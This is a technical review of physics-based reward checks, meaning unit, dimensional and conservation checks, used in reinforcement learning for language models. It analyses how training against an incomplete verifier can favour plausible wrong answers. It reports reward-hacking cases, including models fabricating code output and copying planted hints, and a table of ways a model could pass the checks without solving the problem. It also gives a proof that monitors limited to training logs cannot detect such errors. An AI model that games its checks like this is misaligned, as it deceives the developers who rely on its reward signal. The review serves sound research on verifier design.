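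Some unit errors would also pass a dimensional check. If the answer is 12 metres and a model writes 12 millimetres, the unit is wrong but the dimension is still length. The category in *CMPhysBench* included mistakes of this kind. The engineers may have seen fewer of them than the models made, because the automatic grader marked answers correct when they were off by certain unit factors, such as metres to millimetres.

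Models may also correct unit slips before they answer. Many now write a long private chain of reasoning first, and the experts saw only the final response. Models do sometimes check their own work. Gemini ended one response by checking its units, although it found nothing to correct.

Corrections made in private reasoning can't explain all of the engineering result. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B answered without any separate reasoning, and the experts still found no unit errors in 234 readings of their answers. Either these models rarely make such errors, or the errors were recorded under other labels.

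The mix of errors also changes with the model and its settings. In quantum field theory, conceptual errors made up 23 per cent of failures for the better-scoring half of the models and 47 per cent for the rest. Zhang and colleagues compared 209 pairs of answers to the same problems, written with and without software for algebra and literature search. Calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with the tools, while conceptual errors rose slightly, from 70 to 75. The two settings also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so the tools may not explain the whole change. Whatever the cause, a catch rate measured in one setting may not hold in the other.

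None of these five studies measured the catch rate directly by running a dimensional checker over its wrong answers. A study could do this simply by giving the checker the dimension of every symbol in each problem and counting the wrong answers it rejects. If the true rate were near 2 per cent, about 750 wrong answers would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point, and the 17 models in *CMPhysBench* produced several thousand. Most of the work would be declaring the dimensions and identifying each answer's system of units.

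### How much a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule turns a catch rate into the chance that a passing answer is right. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct and c the share of wrong answers that the check catches. The false acceptance rate is then 1 − c. If the check never rejects a correct answer,

P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 of them, or 60 per cent, right. A check that catches 2 per cent of the 400 errors removes eight wrong answers, leaving 600 correct out of 992, or 60.5 per cent. A check that catches half of the errors removes 200, leaving 600 correct out of 800, or 75 per cent.

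The table gives the chance that a passing answer is correct for models of different accuracy.

| Accuracy before the check | Catches 2% | Catches 30% | Catches 50% | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 33.3% | 71.4% |
| 60% | 60.5% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 92.8% | 94.7% | 98.9% |

The 30 per cent column uses the rough upper limit from the engineers' readings. Even if all the possible hidden cases broke a dimension, a pass would raise confidence only from 60 to 68 per cent. If half of them did, the catch rate would be about 15 per cent and a pass would raise confidence to 64 per cent.

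A check with a low catch rate also rarely distinguishes between responses. If 60 per cent of responses are correct and the check catches 2 per cent of the errors, it rejects only 0.8 per cent of responses. If the failures are independent, every response passes in 88 per cent of groups of 16, and the model learns nothing from the check in those groups. With a catch rate of 50 per cent, that happens in only 3 per cent of groups.

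The formula applies only if the check never rejects a correct answer. Suppose it rejects 5 per cent of correct answers, perhaps because they use natural units or split a logarithm, and catches 2 per cent of wrong ones. If 600 out of 1,000 answers are correct, 570 correct and 392 wrong answers pass. The chance that a passing answer is right is then 59.3 per cent, slightly lower than the 60 per cent before the check.

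The rejections are even more misleading, since 30 of the 38 rejected answers are correct. A pass counts in an answer's favour only if the check rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. When few wrong answers have inconsistent dimensions, even a small rate of false rejection can make a pass count against an answer.

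## Why training against an incomplete check can favour plausible wrong answers

A dimensional check that catches few errors does little harm as a filter, but training on it can change the mix of answers a model gives. If the model is more likely to give a wrong formula that passes the check than the right formula, training can make the right formula rarer while the reward goes up.

### The ideal case: a fixed ratio

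Suppose the verifier gives each response y a reward R(y), which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes y, and π(y) the probability after training. A common training objective is

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses y, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises it.

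*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π by setting the derivative for each response to zero:

R(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + c = 0

Here c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Every accepted answer has R = 1, so the optimum multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. For any two accepted answers a and b,

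π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) helps explain this by splitting the KL divergence penalty into two parts. One depends only on the pass rate, and the other measures changes in relative probabilities among the accepted answers and among the rejected ones. Changing the relative probabilities of two accepted answers therefore adds to the penalty without earning extra reward.

Suppose a model answers a physics question with a wrong textbook formula 30 per cent of the time, the right formula 10 per cent of the time, and something that fails the check 60 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, the optimum gives the wrong formula 62 per cent of the time and the right one 21 per cent. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 75 and 25 per cent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this limit the filtered model, because it matches the starting model with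 the failures removed.

In the ideal case, training against an incomplete check makes the right answer more common, but the hacked share, the share of passing responses that are wrong, stays at 75 per cent.

The ratio of correct answers to accepted errors is fixed only within each prompt. Suppose a model gives 85 per cent correct answers and 5 per cent accepted errors on an easy prompt, and 2 per cent correct answers and 8 per cent accepted errors on a hard one. Over both prompts, the hacked share of passing responses is 13 per cent. If training raises both pass rates to 100 per cent and preserves both ratios, the hacked share rises to 43 per cent, because half of the passing responses now come from the hard prompt, up from a tenth. The share of all responses that are correct still rises, from 43.5 to 57 per cent.

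### How gradient training departs from the ideal

In practice, training changes a model through many small updates, and these can favour one accepted answer over another. The simplest case is a softmax policy, in which each answer has its own adjustable score θ and a probability proportional to exp(θ). Let J be the pass rate, the total probability of all accepted answers. Without a KL penalty, gradient ascent on J raises the score of an accepted answer a at the rate

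π(a)(1 − J)

The log of the ratio π(a)/π(b) is the difference between the two scores, so for two accepted answers it changes at the rate

(1 − J)(π(a) − π(b))

This is positive if a is the likelier answer, so a's probability rises relative to b's. The model samples a more often, so a receives more of the reinforcement.

The table shows how the earlier example changes as the pass rate rises, comparing gradient training with the ideal optimum at the same pass rate. All failures count as a single rejected answer, and all figures are percentages.

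| Pass rate | Gradient: right formula | Gradient: wrong formula | Ideal: right formula | Ideal: wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (start) | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 70 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 80.0 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| 99 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 24.8 | 74.2 |

The right formula becomes slightly more probable at first, because both formulas take probability from the rejected answer. After the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent, the right formula loses more probability to the wrong one than it gains from the rejected answer. A developer who watched only the reward would see it improve steadily throughout.

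If the starting probabilities of the two formulas were swapped, the right one would end at 95 per cent. Training would also favour the right formula if the 30 per cent of accepted errors were split among six different formulas at 5 per cent each, because the right formula would then be the most likely single answer. One common misconception is therefore more likely to displace the right answer than many different errors with the same total probability.

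Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same kind of drift for GRPO, the group-based method used in most of these experiments, with the advantage of a passing response in place of the factor 1 − J. Late in training, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this advantage larger than 1 − J, about ten times larger at a pass rate of 99 per cent. On a single prompt, this speeds up the average drift without changing its path.

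Sampling adds another problem. A formula with a probability of 10 per cent appears at least once in 81 per cent of groups of 16 sampled answers, but one with a probability of 1 per cent appears in only 15 per cent of them. When a formula doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement and loses probability to the answers that are rewarded. In a small simulation with three accepted answers, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated on the one that was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, it concentrated on one of them at random.

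One proposed remedy is to push the model towards giving all accepted answers equally often. This suits a verifier that accepts only correct answers, but with a dimensional check it would also push the model towards giving every wrong formula that passes as often as the correct one.

A KL penalty opposes the drift, but in the softmax example its pull on an answer weakens as that answer becomes rare. The model may also be unable to represent the ideal optimum. Dymetman tested this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a check that the first digit equals the last, which nine sequences pass. The model chose its last digit knowing only the middle one, so it could not learn the rule in general. With β = 0.1, it wrote 000 in 97 per cent of cases, while the ideal optimum would have kept all nine sequences in their original proportions. A weak penalty led to a similar collapse even when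 the model could represent the ideal optimum.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

In the softmax example, each answer has its own score, but a language model's answers share parameters, so updating one affects the others. Moya and colleagues analyse this general case, assuming exact gradient ascent on a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response.

Let p be the pass rate and q the hacked share. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q), and its rate of change is

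(1 − q) · (rate of change of p) − p · (rate of change of q)

Correctness falls when the second term is larger than the first. For example, if the pass rate rises from 70 to 72 per cent while the hacked share rises from 80 to 82 per cent, correctness falls from 14 to about 13 per cent. Moya and colleagues prove that reward hacking, meaning a higher reward with lower correctness, occurs during training exactly when the second term is larger than the first at some moment.

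They then ask what makes the hacked share grow. For accepted errors H, correct responses G and rejected responses N, let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of each group fastest. The log-odds of an accepted error against a correct response, log(q/(1 − q)), change at the rate

p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The two terms in the bracket are:

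- **Correctness-to-hack leakage**, (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N). This is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. A physics example might be a shift towards quoting standard formulas, if that fixes many inconsistent answers but produces even more formulas for the wrong situation. The term can also be negative, which protects correctness.
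- **Hack bias**, q‖s_H − s_G‖². This is never negative. It grows with the hacked share because accepted errors then supply more of the reward.

In the softmax example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows if it is above one half, as it was at the start (75 per cent).

### Experiments with known errors

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial problem with eight prompts, each with 48 possible responses, divided equally among correct responses, errors that the check accepts and responses that it rejects. They set the initial pass rate to two-thirds and varied the hacked share.

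| Initial hacked share | Correctness during training |
|---|---|
| 10% | Rose throughout |
| 30% | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | Fell throughout |

The pass rate rose in all three cases. A small neural network gave the same pattern.

The features of the rejected responses also affected whether and when correctness fell. The researchers held the initial hacked share at 30 per cent and changed only these features, which set the initial leakage to +1, −1 or −3. Hack bias started at 1.2 each time. Correctness began to fall early when the initial leakage was +1 and later when it was −1, but rose throughout when it was −3. The initial false acceptance rate was the same in all three cases, so that rate alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

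They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

Over 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, the pass rate on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, and correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. With a second starting model, correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 per cent. All five runs from the first model showed the same pattern.

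This experiment shows that the effect can be severe, but it doesn't show how common the effect is. The researchers put the tempting wrong answer in every prompt and had already trained the model to copy it. The hacked share was 56 per cent in one starting model and 61 per cent in the other.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't always detect the problem from the training logs alone, even if the logs include every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient.

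Suppose a verifier accepts two formulas, A and B. In one imagined world A is correct and B is wrong, and in another it is the other way round. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the model samples the same responses, makes the same updates and leaves the same record. The proofs draw three conclusions from this:

- No monitor that uses only the record can reliably detect whether accepted errors exist, since the record would be the same if every accepted answer were correct.
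- Even a monitor that knows errors exist cannot guarantee to identify them. For any accepted answer, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the possible worlds.
- No automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. An update that does so in one world does the reverse in the other.

The third result is that a KL penalty limits how far the model moves, and so how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but not whether that probability rises or falls. If the model has already learned to prefer the right answer, pulling it back to its original ratio of right answers to accepted errors makes it worse.

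These results don't apply to a monitor with other information about the subject. A program that calculates energy can reject √(gh) for the falling ball's speed, although a dimensional check logs the same result for √(gh) as for the correct answer, √(2gh).

### Correcting the training with audited answers

Moya and colleagues' solution is to audit some accepted responses to find out whether they are really correct. They then add a correction to training that makes the errors they find less likely. The correction can also make correct answers less likely, because they share parameters with the errors, so the researchers remove the part of it that would change the pass rate. To a first approximation, any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to correct answers.

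They prove that this reduces accepted errors and increases correct answers if the audits cover all the errors the model produces and the correction outweighs the pressure from the reward. Under an additional condition, the hacked share after time t is at most

e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

where λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. The effect of the initial hacked share fades, and a stronger correction lowers the limit that remains.

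The table gives the results for the language model that started at 30.5 per cent correct.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction | One in four | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with simpler correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
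| GRPO with simpler correction | One in four | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The simpler correction, which leaves out the step that protects the pass rate, finished slightly higher than the full method but improved more slowly. After five rounds with full auditing, its correctness on a separate set of prompts was 65.6 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for the full method.

Auditing one response in four took an average of only 72 labels per run. Physics problems would probably need more, because they have many kinds of error, while one error dominated in this task. Each audit also requires a person or system that can recognise the right answer.

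### Random errors and systematic errors

Some earlier theory is more optimistic about imperfect verifiers, because it treats their mistakes as random. If errors depend only on whether a response is correct, Gupta and Joshi explain, they multiply the average training signal by

1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A dimensional check that catches 2 per cent of errors and never rejects a correct answer would have a multiplier of 0.02. Training would be very slow, but it would favour correct answers. If the check also rejected 5 per cent of correct answers, the multiplier would be −0.03 and training would favour wrong answers.

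Physical checks make systematic errors rather than random ones. A dimensional check wrongly accepts √(gh) every time, so the model can learn to rely on that error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming, where incomplete tests pass wrong solutions that look like honest attempts.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by training two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage:

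- When the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one, almost every wrong answer passed after about 50 steps, and accuracy stopped improving.
- When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models reached a plateau below normal accuracy.
- When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero. The models wrote code and then made up its output.

Collapse could occur even when the false acceptance rate started low. A check that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides caused only a plateau, despite its higher error rate. This could matter for energy checks, because a rule that energy must not increase accepts any loss, however large, so its errors are also one-sided.

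### Which physical checks fit the theory

A sound dimensional check satisfies the assumption Moya and colleagues make, but programmed versions may not, since some reject correct answers that use natural units or split a logarithm. These false rejections are probably less serious than accepting wrong answers, since the model can rewrite the same answer in a form that passes. Egashira and colleagues found that rejecting correct answers in one common format only delayed training.

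A naive conservation check breaks the assumption more seriously. In the earlier case of two carts that stick together, a kinetic energy check rejects the correct answer, and changing the answer's format will not help. Suppose a model gives the correct velocity 60 per cent of the time, the wrong elastic answer 10 per cent, and other answers that fail the check 30 per cent. With β = 0.5, even the ideal optimum lowers the correct answer's share to 37 per cent and raises the elastic answer's to 45 per cent. The fixed ratio does not prevent this, because it applies only among accepted answers.

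The reward's effect also depends on how often the check rejects responses. If the check passes 99.2 per cent of them, as in an earlier example, the factor 1 − J is only 0.008, so the reward has little effect, good or bad. The risk of favouring plausible wrong answers is greater on hard problems, where many responses fail the check and few are correct.

### Strategies that physical rewards would favour

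The table lists ways to pass a physical check without solving the problem, and whether researchers have observed them.

| Strategy | Why it can pass | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the unit | A program that finds no unit may have nothing to reject | Predicted |
| Inventing a constant with units | The constant can correct any mismatch | Observed in programs that fit formulas to data; predicted for language models |
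| Giving a trivial solution | A field of zero or an unchanged velocity can satisfy the equations | Observed in physics-informed neural networks; predicted for language models |
| Recalling a familiar formula | It usually has the right dimension | Observed in language models, but not shown to result from a physical reward |
| Stopping within the tolerance | The check accepts near misses | Observed in training on arithmetic; predicted for conservation checks |

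The first strategy is easy to block by giving no unit credit when the unit is missing, as the grading rubric in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. Yang concludes from benchmark scores and a theoretical argument that partial credit in physics training rewarded the form of an answer over its physics, but does not count how often strategies like these occurred.

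Recalling a formula is the behaviour most likely to become more common in training, because models already do it often. Ren and colleagues point out that under an answer reward, guessing and then checking the guess is always better than giving up. A dimensional reward would strengthen this incentive, because even a wrong guess would earn the full reward if it had the right dimensions.

Training can reinforce even a rare strategy. If a model invents a constant in one response in 1,000, only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 will contain such a response. But if that response is the only one in its group to pass the check, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1.00 when half the group passes. Over thousands of prompts, the model could find this trick and training could reinforce it on the problems the model cannot solve.

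## Unit and conservation bonuses added to an answer reward

Researchers who train language models have so far mostly added physical checks to an answer reward rather than replacing it. This lowers the risk, because a physically consistent wrong answer can't outrank a correct one if the correct answer earns far more than any physical bonus. But it can still outrank other wrong answers, and on hard problems most of a model's responses are wrong.

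Yang tested the idea by training the same model with an answer reward alone and with an answer reward plus four shaping terms.

### The five terms and their code

Yang's full reward is the sum of five terms, with a cap of 1.

| Term | Value | Condition in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | +1 | The final answer matches the reference: the same letter, a number within 1 per cent, or an equivalent formula |
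| Format | +0.10 | The response puts a final answer in a box |
| Dimensional consistency | +0.15 | At least one number in the response has a unit after it, and the program recognises every such unit |
| Symbolic form | +0.20 | At least one fraction has a top and bottom that an algebra program can read |
| Conservation | −0.25 | The answer is more than 5 per cent away from the value that balances the energy or momentum |

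In simplified form, the code for the two physical terms is:

```
units = every unit that follows a number in the response
dimension = 0.15 if units and all(recognised(u) for u in units) else 0

required = sum(inputs) - sum(other_outputs)
gap = abs(answer - required) / max(abs(answer), abs(required))
conservation = -0.25 if gap > 0.05 else 0
```

The dimension term searches the whole response, not just the answer, for numbers with units from a list of 32. It doesn't check whether the two sides of an equation have the same dimensions. If a model repeats from the question that a ball falls 20 metres and then gives its landing speed as 14 seconds, it receives the full 0.15. A response written entirely in symbols receives nothing from this term, even if every line is dimensionally homogeneous, because it contains no numbers with units.

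The conservation term is closer to a second check of the answer. The two carts in the earlier elastic collision have a total momentum of 6 kg·m/s, and the heavy cart has 2 kg·m/s after the collision. If the question asks for the light cart's momentum, the code calculates 6 − 2 = 4 and compares the response's answer with 4. An answer of 4.1 passes, while an answer of 3.5 loses 0.25 in reward. The code doesn't add up the momenta calculated in the response, so a contradictory derivation passes if its final answer is close to 4.

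This term also needs someone to record the inputs and outputs for each problem. Yang mentions about 3,100 problems with such a record, more than the 2,268 in the training set, so that figure must describe a larger collection. It is unclear how many training problems the term applied to.

A wrong response scores at most 0.45, and a correct one scores at least 0.85 even with the conservation penalty, so the shaping terms cannot raise a wrong answer above a correct one. They mainly affect how wrong answers rank against each other, because the cap removes most of their effect on correct answers. A correct answer with no units and no fractions already scores 1 unless it receives the penalty.

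### An example with eight responses

Yang illustrates the two rewards with eight responses to a mechanics question whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are correct. Of the other four, one gives 19.8, a small arithmetic slip just outside the 1 per cent tolerance, and two give 42.0, which is badly wrong.

| Response | Answer reward | Advantage | Full reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four responses) | 1 | +1.00 | 1.00 | +0.96 |
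| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction only | 0 | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units only | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.59 |

The full-reward advantages in the table are calculated from the rewards beside them, which have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.392. Yang reports slightly different advantages, from +1.04 to −1.69, which do not follow from those rewards.

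Both rewards favour the correct answers, but the full reward discourages the near miss about twice as strongly as the well-presented 42.0. The conservation term is zero for every response in this example. If the problem had a recorded balance that required 19.6, both 42.0 responses would lose 0.25 and the near miss would become the highest-scoring wrong answer. The term would help then because it would use information about the right answer.

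The effect is stronger when the model finds no correct answer. Suppose the four wrong responses formed a group of their own:

| Response | Full reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | +1.23 |
| 42.0, with a fraction only | 0.30 | +0.31 |
| 19.8, with units only | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| No final answer | 0.00 | −1.54 |

The answer reward alone gives all four responses zero, so the model would learn nothing from this group. Adding the bonuses makes the badly wrong answer of 42.0 more likely.

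Yang removed problems that the starting model always or never solved, but a group of responses to one of the remaining problems can still be all correct or all incorrect. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, 44 per cent of groups of 16 will contain no correct response.

A single correct response may not be enough to prevent the problem either. Suppose a group of 16 has one correct response and 15 wrong ones, of which five score 0.45, five score 0.25 and five score 0. The correct response gets an advantage of +2.79, compared with +3.87 under the answer reward alone. Each wrong response scoring 0.45 gets +0.66 instead of −0.26, so together those five have a larger total advantage than the correct response.

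This effect disappears once every response has a box, a recognised unit and a fraction. Every wrong answer then scores 0.45, so the bonuses no longer distinguish between responses, and the advantages are the same as under an answer reward alone. The distortion should therefore be worst while the model is still learning to include all three, unless some responses keep missing a bonus.

Yang found that the shaping terms changed the order of 14.3 per cent of the response pairs within groups. In 87 per cent of those changes, both answers were wrong, so the answer reward alone would have tied them. Yang argues that these changes mostly rewarded presentation, which a model can improve without solving the problem.

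Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 under any reward that varies within the group, including the full reward. Yang's point that a pass-or-fail answer reward gives them a variance of 1, which Yang calls the maximum, is therefore a weaker argument. Yang is right that shaping terms reduce the average advantage of correct answers, though the drop in the recalculated example is small, from 1.00 to 0.96.

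### Results after 60 steps

Both runs started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model that reads text and images, and used the same 2,268 problems. The table gives the percentage of open-ended problems that each model solved after 60 training steps, as judged by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Benchmark | Before training | Answer reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
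| OlympiadBench (physics) | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

The model scored 8.9, 4.9 and 6.4 points higher with the answer reward alone than with the full reward on the first three benchmarks, and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. On multiple-choice questions, it scored up to 0.6 points higher with the full reward. Training with the full reward still more than doubled the model's score on PhysOlym-A, Yang's new set of olympiad problems, but the model gained less than it did from the answer reward alone.

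How much of the difference is due to chance is hard to tell, because Yang trained with the full reward only once. The answer reward had three runs with different random seeds:

| Benchmark | Answer reward, three runs | Full reward, one run |
|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2, 43.1, 43.4 | 23.3 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 45.4, 45.3, 48.0 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6, 25.0, 28.2 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench | 37.0, 36.1, 30.4 | 37.7 |

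On PhysReason, changing the seed moved the answer reward's score by 11 points, more than the 8.9-point gap between the rewards, and the full reward might vary just as much. The evidence is better on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A, where the answer reward's runs were close together and the full reward's run was about five or six points below the lowest of them. The number of problems still limits the precision. With 692 problems in OlympiadBench, the 4.9-point gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the two models' errors are independent.

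The choice of judge also affects the comparison. Yang regraded some of the responses with Qwen3-32B, a more lenient model. On PhysReason, this put the full reward ahead of the answer reward, at 53.5 per cent against 51.9. On PhysUniBench, the full reward's lead grew from 0.7 to 3.6 points. Yang suggests that the full reward taught the model to write tidy, nearly correct answers that a lenient judge accepts. This fits the theory, but Yang didn't check it by reading the disputed answers. The second judge did not grade the full-reward model on the other two benchmarks, so that model's results there depend on one judge.

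The experiment also cannot show which term caused the harm. Yang planned runs that would add the terms one at a time or remove one from the full set, but left them for later work. The planned comparison uses a multiple-choice test on which models trained with the two complete rewards scored 78.0 and 78.3 per cent, so it would probably reveal little unless it also included open-ended problems.

### Consistent shortcuts in the starting model

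Yang also read 30 of the roughly 92 PhysOlym-A problems that the model failed before training but solved after training with the answer reward. One recurring mistake was a shortcut whose result had the right dimension but the wrong value. This is direct evidence that models make errors that a dimensional check accepts, although Yang does not say how many of the 30 cases involved this mistake.

The starting model made these mistakes before any training on units, so they don't show that a unit bonus makes such shortcuts more common. Yang attributes the improvement to the choice of training problems, but no separate run tested this.

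Another recurring mistake was failing to box the final answer. The answer reward corrected this without a format bonus, because a response must have a boxed answer to receive the 1 for correctness.

### A rubric with a reference unit

*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* used a more demanding unit test. It asks the model to state its unit separately, and a judge, the language model GPT-oss 120B, compares it with a reference unit for the problem. The judge scores the rest of the response at the same time, and the reward is a weighted sum:

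0.50 × correctness + 0.15 × principle + 0.10 × unit + 0.15 × reasoning + 0.08 × format

Each score is between 0 and 1. The principle score tests whether the response names a physical law that governs the problem. If the response has no valid reasoning, the total falls by 40 per cent. A small length penalty also applies.

Unlike Yang's code, the judge rejects seconds as the unit of a speed. But it still accepts 14 m/s for the falling ball when the answer is 19.8 m/s, because the unit is right. A program extracted 2,378 of the reference units from the answers to the 3,000 problems, and GPT-5 labelled the remaining 622, flagging 243 as ambiguous. The judge needs these references, so a developer can't use it to train on problems without them.

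The researchers trained two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo2-O 7B, on problems from the PhyX benchmark and compared the rubric with a simpler reward for format and a correct answer. Claude Haiku 5.5, a judge the models had not trained against, graded the final tests. The table gives mean percentages and standard deviations across three training runs of each configuration.

| Model and reward | PhyX | MMMU physics | SciBench |
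|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | 4.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma, format and answer | 18.3 ± 3.3 | 25.5 ± 0.9 | 21.3 ± 2.8 |
| Gemma, rubric | 17.8 ± 2.5 | 23.6 ± 4.5 | 21.9 ± 2.5 |
| Molmo, before training | 5.7 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Molmo, format and answer | 8.5 ± 2.1 | 14.7 ± 1.8 | 14.8 ± 5.7 |
| Molmo, rubric | 4.9 ± 4.3 | 7.3 ± 6.4 | 6.0 ± 5.3 |

The two rewards worked about equally well for Gemma. For Molmo, the rubric's averages were lower on all three benchmarks, but its runs varied widely. The standard deviation is close to 88 per cent of the mean on each benchmark, about what one failed run near zero and two similar successful runs would give. If so, the successful runs averaged about 7.4 per cent on PhyX, not far below the simpler reward's average. The rubric may therefore have made training less reliable for Molmo without making successful runs much worse.

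Neither result isolates the effect of the unit term, which is only a tenth of the reward. The rubric also adds scores for the principle and the reasoning, and it changes how the judge is asked about correctness.

### What improved during training

The training logs show the unit term more clearly because they include every score. The table compares average scores from the first ten and last ten training steps, counting only responses in the required format.

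| Score | Molmo | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Principle | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Reasoning | 0.38 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.55 |
| Correctness | about 0.06 throughout | 0.26 to 0.14 |

Both models got better at stating the right unit while their correctness scores stayed flat or fell. The theory of accepted errors predicts that this can happen. Gemma's fall may not mean that it became less accurate, since its accuracy on the separate PhyX test rose from 4.7 to 17.8 per cent. Few of its responses may have had the required format at first, and those may have been on easier problems.

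The logs also show how little a correct unit says about an answer:

| | Molmo | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all responses in the required format | 7% | 17% |
| Correct, if the unit was right | 7.7% | 18.3% |
| Correct, if the unit was wrong or missing | 4.3% | 9.2% |

For Gemma, a right unit raised the chance of a correct answer by little more than one percentage point. Part of this small link is built in, because the judge's instructions require a fully correct answer to have the right unit. Within Gemma's groups, reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.72 with correctness, compared with 0.35 for units. However, one judge call produced all the scores, which may have made them agree more than they should.

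Late in training, the unit test still rejected 12 to 14 per cent of responses, and nearly all of those rejected were presumably wrong. In the studies of wrong answers, graders labelled far fewer, under 1 per cent, as unit errors. The figures are not directly comparable, because these models are weak and the test also rejects missing units and units of the right dimension but the wrong size. Still, the gap supports the suspicion that error labels understate how many answers have a faulty unit.

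The minor terms had more influence than expected from their weights. The researchers used the logs to recalculate the advantages with different terms included, and counted the groups in which responses received different rewards.

| Terms included | Molmo: groups with a signal | Gemma: groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 28% | 39% |
| Correctness and unit | 54% | 57% |
| All terms | 89% | 95% |

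In more than half of the groups, then, correctness did not distinguish between the responses, so the other terms determined which ones were reinforced. The same happens in Yang's example when all the answers are wrong. A weight of 0.10 does little to limit their effect in such groups. If eight wrong responses differ only in that six have the right unit, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight and gives those six an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73.

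The main argument for adding unit and conservation bonuses is that they provide extra signal, but in these experiments that signal didn't raise accuracy. The researchers conclude that the unit and principle scores are easy to satisfy and only weakly related to correctness.

### A real dimensional check, used as a gate

In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) did use a true dimensional check on formulas. They trained a language model to find a formula that fits a set of measurements. Their program computes the formula's dimension by working up its tree, as in the algorithm described earlier, and compares it with the dimension of the target quantity.

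The program has every symbol's dimension because the researchers assigned a physical quantity to each symbol when they built the problems. They generated about 160,000 random formulas and chose quantities at random, trying again until the dimensions matched. They therefore didn't have to list the dimensions for each problem by hand, but the resulting formulas are not laws of physics.

Their check multiplies the rest of the reward:

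R = R_parse · R_dim · (weighted sum of structure, equivalence and fit)

R_parse is 1 if the program can read the formula, and R_dim is 1 if the dimensions match. If either is 0, the whole reward is 0. The three remaining scores compare the formula with the correct one and with the data. A formula gets no reward just for having matching dimensions, but it can get partial credit for resembling the correct formula.

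Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the share of accurate formulas from 43.8 to 46.5 per cent on Yao and colleagues' own benchmark. They did not train a version without the gate, so its contribution is unknown. Training with physical descriptions of the variables, including their dimensions, raised accuracy by less than one percentage point and slightly worsened the average fit to the data.

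### Names that promise more than the code tests

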